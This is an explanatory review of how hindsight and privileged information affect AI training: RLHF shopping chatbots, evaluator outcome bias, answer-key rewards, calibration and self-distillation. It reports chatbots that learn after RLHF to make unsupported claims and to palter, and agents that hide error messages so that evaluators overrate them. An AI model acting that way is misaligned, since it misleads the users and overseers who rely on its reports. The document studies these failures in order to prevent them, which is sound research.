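In some shopping scenarios, the chatbot's data list a feature as "not specified". These cases test more directly how it handles uncertainty, since it has no known fact to report. Liang and colleagues give three examples.

In the first example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that B has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it. The one trained on partial hindsight recommends C and does not mention B. In the second example, about televisions that can play 3D films, the hindsight-trained chatbot tells the customer that the cheapest model's 3D capability is not specified and recommends the cheaper of the other two.

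The researchers present the third example as a failure. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B have them and cost $950 and $770, while C costs $584 and its racks are not specified. The hindsight-trained chatbot tells the customer that A is the only suitable option. She buys it and learns that its racks are adjustable, so she has no reason to complain. By the utility rule, her purchase is worth about 0.81, or 0.61 if C has adjustable racks too. The researchers explain that with partial hindsight, the customer learns nothing about the items she did not buy, so training may still encourage the chatbot to conceal prices.

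In all three examples, the hindsight-trained chatbot recommends a product that definitely has the feature. That is usually sensible, but whether it is the best advice depends on how likely the feature is in the product where it is unspecified. In the first example, let q be the probability that television B has 8K resolution. Buying B is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it does not, for an average of 2q − 1. Buying C is worth 1,010/1,438, or about 0.70, if B has 8K resolution and 1 if it does not. B is the better purchase only when q is above about 0.87.

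An evaluator who always preferred the store with the better result would favour B whenever q was above 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.87, hindsight comparisons could therefore teach the chatbot to recommend the gamble, as they did with drug A. A real evaluator might penalise the chatbot for bluffing even when it happened to be right. What the chatbot learns also depends on how often the simulator supplies a feature that the data leave out. If the simulator usually treats such features as missing, the chatbot can learn to avoid these products without learning how likely they really are to have the feature. Avoiding the unspecified product is consistent with all of these possibilities, so the three examples do not distinguish between them.

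### How often chatbots claim to know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, measured how RLHF affects unsupported claims. It borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. The team gave 3,600 scenarios to chatbots that had received RLHF in the shopping task. In each scenario, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Another language model classified what the chatbot claimed. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

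| What the chatbot's data show | Claims the feature is present | Expresses uncertainty | Claims the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Before RLHF, the chatbot usually said that it lacked information. Afterwards it did so less than a tenth of the time and usually claimed that the feature was present. The results for Llama-2-7B were similar, and its rate of false assurances about unspecified features rose from 22.3% to 79.1%. For Llama-3-8B, RLHF multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the feature was unspecified and by about 16 when the data showed it was absent.

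A customer who rates the conversation immediately cannot tell a confirmed answer from an invented one, and she prefers either to an admission of ignorance. The researchers did not run this test on chatbots trained with hindsight. Doing so would be useful because it would show how often those chatbots admit uncertainty, not just whether they recommend a suitable product.

The study also asked whether the chatbots had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. The researchers asked each chatbot whether a product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They recorded its claim to the customer as y, equal to 1 for a positive claim and 0 for a negative one, and calculated

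Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A chatbot that systematically claimed the opposite of its beliefs would also score near 0, so the researchers check the sign of the correlation to detect lying. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the chatbots became less committed to reporting what they believed and did not become much more confused about the products.

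This fits the argument that immediate ratings reward the claim regardless of the evidence behind it. But the question about belief allowed only "yes" or "no", so a chatbot could not answer that its data was inconclusive. The researchers also acknowledge that the probability of the first word may not fully reflect a model's uncertainty.

RLHF also made subtler forms of misleading advice more common. The most harmful was *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Holding the other forms constant, a reply that contained paltering lowered the customer's utility by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it. Partial hindsight may be a weak defence against paltering, since a customer who buys an overpriced dishwasher never learns what the chatbot left out. The labels for these forms are uncertain because a language model assigned them. In a check on 30 scenarios,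 it agreed with the majority of human judges about paltering 70% of the time.

The researchers also count *weasel words*, vague qualifiers such as "might" and "could", though an honest adviser needs these words too. In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with high dynamic range (HDR), and the data do not specify whether any of the three models has it. Before RLHF, the chatbot recommends one but says it is not certain about HDR and that she should check the specifications. After RLHF, it tells her that two of the three are likely to have HDR. Both replies contain a hedge, but nothing in the data supports the claim in the second.

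## How knowing the outcome distorts an evaluator's judgement

Evaluators who see the result of an agent's advice are harder to fool, but they may judge the agent unfairly. Suppose the doctor is 95% sure that a patient has condition 1. With no test available, she gives drug A, the best choice at those odds. The patient turns out to have condition 2 and gets worse. An evaluator might accept that the odds were 95% and still rate the decision lower than if the patient had recovered, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. Or the evaluator might show *hindsight bias*, believing that the doctor should have seen condition 2 coming and that the odds of condition 1 were really about 80%. At 80%, drug A would average only 60, so giving it would have been a mistake.

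An evaluator can have good reason to take the outcome into account. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) points out that someone who doesn't know what a doctor knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of bad reasoning. The outcome of one case can also improve estimates of the odds in similar cases. To demonstrate outcome bias, an experiment has to give the evaluator everything the decision-maker knew and vary only the result.

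### Hindsight bias

In the classic 1975 paper on hindsight bias, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence that named one of the four as the true outcome, whether or not it was. In one group, students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% for those who were told that the British had won. Naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. This roughly doubled the odds, with a larger effect on the odds of less likely outcomes.

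Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether the bias affects judgements of negligence. They asked 76 students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage. Under a common legal test, the city should pay if the precaution costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability, so it should hire the operator if the probability of a flood is above 10%. When students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, 24% chose to hire the operator. When they heard almost the same evidence at a trial after a flood, 57% found the city responsible. Students given the trial version also gave higher estimates of the probability of a flood, so a tendency to look for someone to blame at a trial may not fully explain the difference.

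Replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. The evidence is stronger for judgements of blame. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) reports ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. It found that a harmful outcome made the harm seem more probable in retrospect, which made the people being judged seem more negligent and culpable.

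### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey wanted to isolate the direct effect of the outcome, so they told participants the probability of each outcome. In one case, a man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on the outcome.

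Another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker could not have had any extra information. A man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the safe choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Across all the gambles, the outcome of the rejected option had about half as much effect on ratings as the outcome of the chosen one.

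*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger difference than in the original study. This may be because each person saw only one version, whereas many of the original students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Most participants thought the outcome should count, and the 44 who said it should not still gave higher ratings after a success.

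*They should have known better*, a study of moral judgements about accidents, argues that researchers have often overestimated the effect of outcomes. When a description doesn't mention whether anyone was careless, people often assume that someone was and judge them for it. This objection applies less to the roulette experiment, which left little room for carelessness.

### Language models as evaluators

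Language models now do much of the judging in training, and there is some evidence that knowing the outcome affects them too. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility, in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people. It also cites a 2026 study in which models' judgements shifted when they saw a patient's complete clinical timeline.

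Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck affects the lessons that models write for themselves. In each of 256 invented tasks, a model read about an earlier run in which an agent had used either the more reliable or the less reliable of two tools and had succeeded or failed. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome regardless of which tool the agent used. The model wrote a lesson from the run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson along with the full record of both tools. When the more reliable tool had failed by chance, the new session chose the less reliable one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

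The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool had stopped working properly, so some of the switching may have been reasonable. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no corresponding effect. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect, and any effect in the other five was small.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which compares different kinds of AI judge, describes a related weakness called *fallacy oversight*, in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the final answer is correct. None of this evidence measures how much a chance outcome changes a judge model's score for another agent's decision, which would matter most for training.

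### When the bias changes what an agent learns

Training depends on the expected verdict, so a bias has to change how the actions rank on average before it can change which one the agent learns to prefer. Suppose an evaluator's rating is

v(s, a) = q(a) + k u(s, a),

where q(a) is her opinion of the decision given what the agent knew, u(s, a) is the value of the result, and k is the strength of her outcome bias. The expected verdict is then q(a) + k Σₛ b(s | h) u(s, a), which is her opinion plus k times the expected result. If her opinion already ranks the actions by expected result, the bias adds noise but doesn't change the ranking. If her opinion is wrong, the bias may even correct it.

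This is no longer true if blame is out of proportion to the harm. Patients who have condition 1 with probability 0.95 average 90 on drug A and 80 on drug C. If the evaluator grades each drug by its result but subtracts a further D points whenever the patient gets worse, drug A's expected grade is 90 − 0.05D, which is below drug C's when D is more than 200. The program will then learn to give these patients drug C, although they would do better on average with drug A. If D is 1,000, it will give drug A only when the probability of condition 1 is above 98.3%, although drug A has the better average result above 90%. Hindsight bias could produce such blame, because in Fischhoff's experiments it had the largest effect on people's estimates of the odds of unlikely outcomes.

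Kamin and Rachlinski predict that hindsight bias in court will lead people to spend too much on precautions. In their example, this depends on the size of the penalty. If the real probability of a flood is 6% and a court makes the city pay the full $1 million after every flood, going without an operator costs the city an average of $60,000 a year, which is less than the operator costs. The city would hire one only if each flood cost it more than about $1.67 million, for example because of legal fees and damage to its reputation. With several levels of precaution to choose from, overspending could save the city money at a smaller penalty, because a city that meets even an excessive standard escapes liability for any remaining accidents.

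Agents can also learn excess caution if evaluators overlook the harm from inaction. Baron and Hershey note that in medicine, people usually don't know what would have happened under the other choice. An evaluator who sees a patient do well on drug C will not find out that drug A would have worked better. If a patient gets worse without treatment, the evaluator may blame the disease. Doing nothing would then get a neutral rating however much harm it did. If drug C were unavailable and drug A's failures drew enough blame, the program could learn to choose no treatment.

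Choosing which cases to review can have a similar effect. Baron and Hershey remark that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. If evaluators see only the failures, drug A appears to be worth −100 and the program will avoid it. If they see only the successes, the program will gamble on drug A, as it would if it trained only on the records of patients who improved.

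An experiment on question answering suggests that systematic errors of this kind are the most likely to spread. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models in 814 runs to answer questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer but did not apply the error to other questions. When the judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the model applied the mistake more widely. In one case, changing 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The experiment did not involve lucky or unlucky outcomes, but a tendency to blame risky choices is also an error about a whole kind of case.

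### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may know some things the agent did not and still miss a lot of what happened. In the shopping experiments with simulated hindsight, for example, customers learned about the item they had bought but not about the alternatives. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses what agents learn from RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happened. In its examples, an agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output.

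Let J be the agent's true average performance, E⁺ the average amount by which evaluators overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. The performance they perceive is

J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Training increases this total, so it can favour an agent with a lower J if E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. *Deceptive inflation* means increasing E⁺, for example by hiding error messages so that a failed command leaves a clean log. *Overjustification* means giving up some real performance to reduce E⁻, for example by producing a long, detailed log to prove that a command worked, even though the user would rather not read it. An agent has less reason to hide errors from a more suspicious evaluator, but too much suspicion encourages it to overjustify.

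Both failures can occur in the doctor's problem at the original odds. Suppose the program gives drug A but records the result only when the patient recovers, and the evaluator reads only the program's notes. If she assumes unrecorded results are worth 60 on average, she rates drug A at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 and ranks it above drug C, although drug A's true average is 20. She would rank drug C higher only if she valued unrecorded results at less than 50.

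Now suppose she doubts that drug C works and rates an undocumented recovery at 60, when its true value is 80. The program can order an unnecessary scan that proves the patient recovered but lowers the true value to 70. With that proof, she rates the outcome at 70, so the program learns to order the scan.

Later work shows that a judge model may detect few faults when it sees only part of a run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter language model then judged each run from the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault did not change the reply, so the model saw the same text as in the correct runs and could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. Across all the faults that left the outcome intact, it flagged 45% of runs, only about 5 percentage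 points more than among the correct versions. Training an agent on these verdicts would do little to discourage a bad procedure that happened to end well.

### Asking evaluators to judge what was known

Evaluators find it very hard to judge a decision only on what the agent knew at the time, even when told to. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 without the instruction. In one version of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial, the judge warned participants about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. In that version, 56% found the city responsible, compared with 58% without the warning.

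Kamin and Rachlinski also report that encouraging people to try harder, or paying them for unbiased answers, had not reduced hindsight bias in earlier attempts. Asking people to write down why things might have turned out differently helped somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias.

Instructions may work somewhat better on language models. Nakayashiki added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given only what was known before the outcome. After a chance failure, this note reduced how often the model chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction reduced the rate to 3.1%. It was the same after successes and failures, and it allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. Neither instruction eliminated the effect.

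Withholding the result is more reliable. Legal scholars have proposed this for negligence trials, but jurors will usually guess that an accident has happened. Developers can do it more easily, because they control what each evaluator sees. But an evaluator who doesn't know the result may believe what the agent tells her, as the customers did when they rated the shopping chatbots immediately.

The developer can reduce both problems by showing the evaluator the agent's evidence but not the result. The evaluator would then see that the television's resolution was "not specified" and that the chatbot had no basis for promising 8K. In the doctor's problem, she would see probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and prefer drug C. The developer still has to check those probabilities against actual results. If the program's evidence wrongly puts the probability of condition 1 at 0.95, an evaluator who never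 sees the patients' results will keep approving drug A.

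## Grading against an answer key: guessing, abstaining and confidence

Developers often avoid using human evaluators by training language models on questions with known answers. A program gives 1 if the model's answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe it as the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The key is privileged information, since the model can't see it when answering. A lucky guess gets the same mark as an answer the model had good reason to give.

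### Why a guess never scores less than "I don't know"

Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Giving that answer earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so answering is better unless p is 0. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it will still score higher than a model that always says "I don't know".

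Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any beliefs the model might have about the key. The proof assumes only that abstaining earns 0 and that at least one answer on a finite list earns 1, so some answer must have a positive chance of earning the mark.

In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that in eight attempts the model makes one lucky guess, gives six wrong answers and once says "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages "I don't know" exactly as strongly as each wrong answer. If all eight attempts earn 0, there is no difference to learn from, so the pressure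 against abstaining comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A developer who wants the model to answer only above a confidence of t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which a later version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. One that is 60% sure averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The developer can get the same effect by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error.

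In the doctor's problem, choosing drug C corresponds to answering "I don't know". Compared with drug C, the right risky drug gains 20 and the wrong one loses 180, which is nine times as much. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9, and drug A becomes the better choice above that same probability.

A chatbot's developer can't as easily choose one penalty for all errors, because the harm from an error depends on the question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast the harm from inventing a meaning for an acronym with the harm from a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry. They propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

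### Where hallucinations come from

Kalai and colleagues use these incentives to explain why *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements, persist. Their account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by only reciting true documents, but it would then be bad at predicting new text. They prove that a model that predicts well will make some kinds of error even if every training document is true.

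The proof turns writing into a classification test. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least

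2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model and the true source give to the statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict better simply by rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell whether a birthday is correct for someone it has never read about. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many are missing from the data. If 20% of a billion training examples are facts that appear only once, the full formula gives a minimum hallucination rate of about 19%, less δ. With only a million examples, the minimum is below 8%.

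This result extends Kalai and Vempala's 2024 work. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework has no standard of truth beyond what the source documents could contain. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits. The newer analysis lets the researcher decide which statements are errors, but it still assumes that the training data contain no errors.

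The share of facts that appear only once also does not explain every hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store lists of publications. They do not claim that hallucination is inevitable after further training, since a developer could build a system that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise says "I don't know".

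### Do benchmarks keep models guessing?

Further training has not solved the problem because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims. Several of the others also use language models to compare answers with the key. These graders sometimes accept a wrong answer, which rewards guessing even more.

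OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. This shows that scoring by accuracy creates an incentive to guess, but not how much that incentive has influenced developers' decisions. The link is more direct in RLVR, where the right-or-wrong mark is itself the reward.

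The 2026 version adds an experiment on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models released in 2025. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the effect when the question mentioned no penalty. The percentages of wrong and missing answers are derived from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

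| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. But at a penalty of zero the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so part of the improvement came from adapting the check to the rubric.

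Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to ordinary use. A model could do well on open rubrics by abstaining only when it sees a stated penalty, and still guess whenever users don't state one. With only three possible marks, a model also gets no credit for a useful hedge, such as naming the right season when it doesn't know the exact date, and a small error is marked the same as a large one.

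### Teaching confidence with the same key

The developer can have the model state how likely its answer is to be right, instead of deciding in advance when it should abstain. Each user can then choose how high that probability must be before they accept an answer. The developer has to grade the probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the model its best average score when it states the probability it believes. A standard example is the *Brier score*, (q − c)², where q is the stated probability and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

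Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual mark. Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model scores best by stating an honest probability. Its average score is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For the doctor's patients, a program that diagnoses condition 1 and states 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average. Claiming certainty lowers the average to 0.20, and diagnosing condition 2 with an honest 40% gives 0.16.

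The mark for a right answer is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a program could answer "neither condition", state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Some other proper scoring rules fail even with the mark included. The logarithmic score, for example, adds log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Under this rule, the honest 60% diagnosis would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 and the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0, so training would favour the wrong answer. Giving more weight to right answers would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the logarithmic score can change arbitrarily fast near 0.

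Training on the Brier reward R is equivalent to training with marks for abstaining, averaged over every threshold. Suppose the grader picks a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, and abstains otherwise. Averaged over t, it scores q + (1 − q²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong. Both equal 1/2 + R/2, so maximising the average score also maximises R.

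### How well calibration rewards work

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They also trained separate copies on mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy and *calibration error*, which is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

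| Training and test questions | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, RLVR | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, then six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, then five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

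RLCR gave much better probabilities with almost no loss of accuracy on the kind of question it trained on. The RLVR model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. That error was still lower than the untrained model's, because the RLVR model was right more often. On other datasets, where RLVR barely improved accuracy, it made calibration worse.

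A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a model that answered about 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and stated 63% confidence on every one would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, RLCR assigns higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. On mathematics the figure is 67%, while a separate classifier trained to judge the RLVR model's answers scores 78%. However, the classifier generalised less well to other datasets and requires a second large model.

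Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without this analysis. On unfamiliar questions, however, the RLCR model could give several contradictory answers with high confidence when asked the same question repeatedly.

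### Training on surprises

In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ask the model, after it acts but before it sees the result, to predict success or failure or to say that it is uncertain. An attempt counts as a surprise if the model predicted success and the key marks it as a failure, or the reverse. Training multiplies the usual loss for a surprising attempt by 1 + α, where α is normally 1.

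They justify this by dividing the variation in results into a part that would remain even with the privileged information and a part that it would explain. The model cannot predict the second part when it acts. For a program that always diagnoses condition 1, all of the variation is in the second part, because the true condition determines the result.

But this creates a problem for the method. Suppose the program correctly rates a diagnosis of condition 1 as likely to succeed and a diagnosis of condition 2 as likely to fail. Every patient with condition 2 produces a surprise, whichever diagnosis the program gives. With α = 1, these patients count twice, as they did when the colleague doubled their grades. Condition 2 then looks more common than condition 1, so the program would learn to diagnose it and be wrong more often. The program can avoid this by marking its predictions as uncertain,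 because the method treats uncertain predictions as neutral. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra weight disappears as the model's predictions improve, but some surprises will remain wherever results depend on facts the model cannot see.

In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model answered science questions. The researchers compared their method with three versions of the same training, which put extra weight on no attempts, on randomly chosen attempts, or on all failures.

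| Extra weight on | Average accuracy | Failures among predicted successes, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Random attempts | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% |
| Surprises, α = 0.5 | 65.7% | 20.9% |
| Surprises, α = 1 | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| Surprises, α = 2 | 65.8% | 24.9% |

The small gain in accuracy probably has little to do with surprises, since random weights also produced one. The model's predictions improved too, but weighting all failures produced most of that gain. In a separate test with longer conversations, the strongest setting cut failures among predicted successes to 2.5%, partly because the model had started to predict failure almost every time.

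Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid the loss of accuracy that calibration rewards are said to cause, but Damani and colleagues measured a loss of less than one percentage point on familiar questions. RLCR also produces a probability that a user can compare with a threshold, whereas Prospective Hindsight gives only a prediction of success, failure or uncertainty.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

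An answer key can also supply text for the model to copy. In *fine-tuning*, developers train an existing model on sample questions with written answers. The writer may know facts that the model does not, so the model is like a student imitating an expert who can see more than the student can.

Suppose the samples are 1,000 questions about birthdays, each with the correct date, and the model already learned 600 of those dates in pretraining. It has to memorise the other 400 one by one, and none of the samples shows it saying "I don't know". This trains the model to give a date even when someone asks about another birthday it has never seen.

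*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for this concern. According to Kalai and colleagues, it found that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later. That pattern would make sense if a model first learned to use what it already knew and only later memorised the unfamiliar answers.

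Adding training samples in which the writer admits ignorance may not help much, because they show what the writer doesn't know, which may differ from what the model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate for pretraining applies even when the training documents contain many abstentions. A developer could instead test the model first and use "I don't know" as the training answer for the 400 birthdays it gets wrong. This works only if the model can recognise which facts it knows. Otherwise it will learn to abstain at random on about 40% of such questions. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity contains some information about whether their answers are right.

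*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also considers forgetting and includes a mathematical law of it in its analysis. Damani and colleagues saw a possible case of forgetting when they fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 examples before using RLCR. The examples contained the model's own solutions, followed by another model's analysis of how uncertain they were. On other datasets, calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%, and the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's existing knowledge.

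Forgetting and bluffing need different remedies. A developer could distinguish them by retesting the model on facts it knew before fine-tuning and on facts it never knew. Forgetting would cause new errors on the first set, while bluffing would cause wrong answers on the second set where the model previously said it didn't know.

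## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

A right-or-wrong mark contains very little information about a long solution. If a model makes one slip in a thousand words of algebra, the whole solution gets 0, and training discourages the good steps along with the bad one. *Self-distillation* replaces the single mark with a judgement of every word. The developer makes a copy of the model, shows it the answer, and trains the original to continue its own attempts as the copy would. The copy is no more capable than the original, but it has extra information, like the robot experts that could see the full state of a simulator. The original may again learn to act on information it will not have.

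### How the copy judges an attempt

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. The Qwen3 models used in most of these experiments have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, describes the training loop. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt. The copy, which acts as the teacher, receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to do its own reasoning. It reads the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position, but writes no text itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

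Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the student has written "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 =". The student gives a probability of 0.5 to "68" and 0.3 to "58". A copy that has seen the answer, 408, might give 0.95 to "68", so training makes "68" more likely, whichever number the student writes next.

The loss for an attempt y of N tokens is

L = (1/N) Σₙ D[ p_T(· | x, z, y_<n), p_S(· | x, y_<n) ],

where x is the problem, z is the privileged information, y_<n is the attempt up to position n, and p_T and p_S are the copy's and the student's probabilities. D measures how far apart they are, usually with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

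KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

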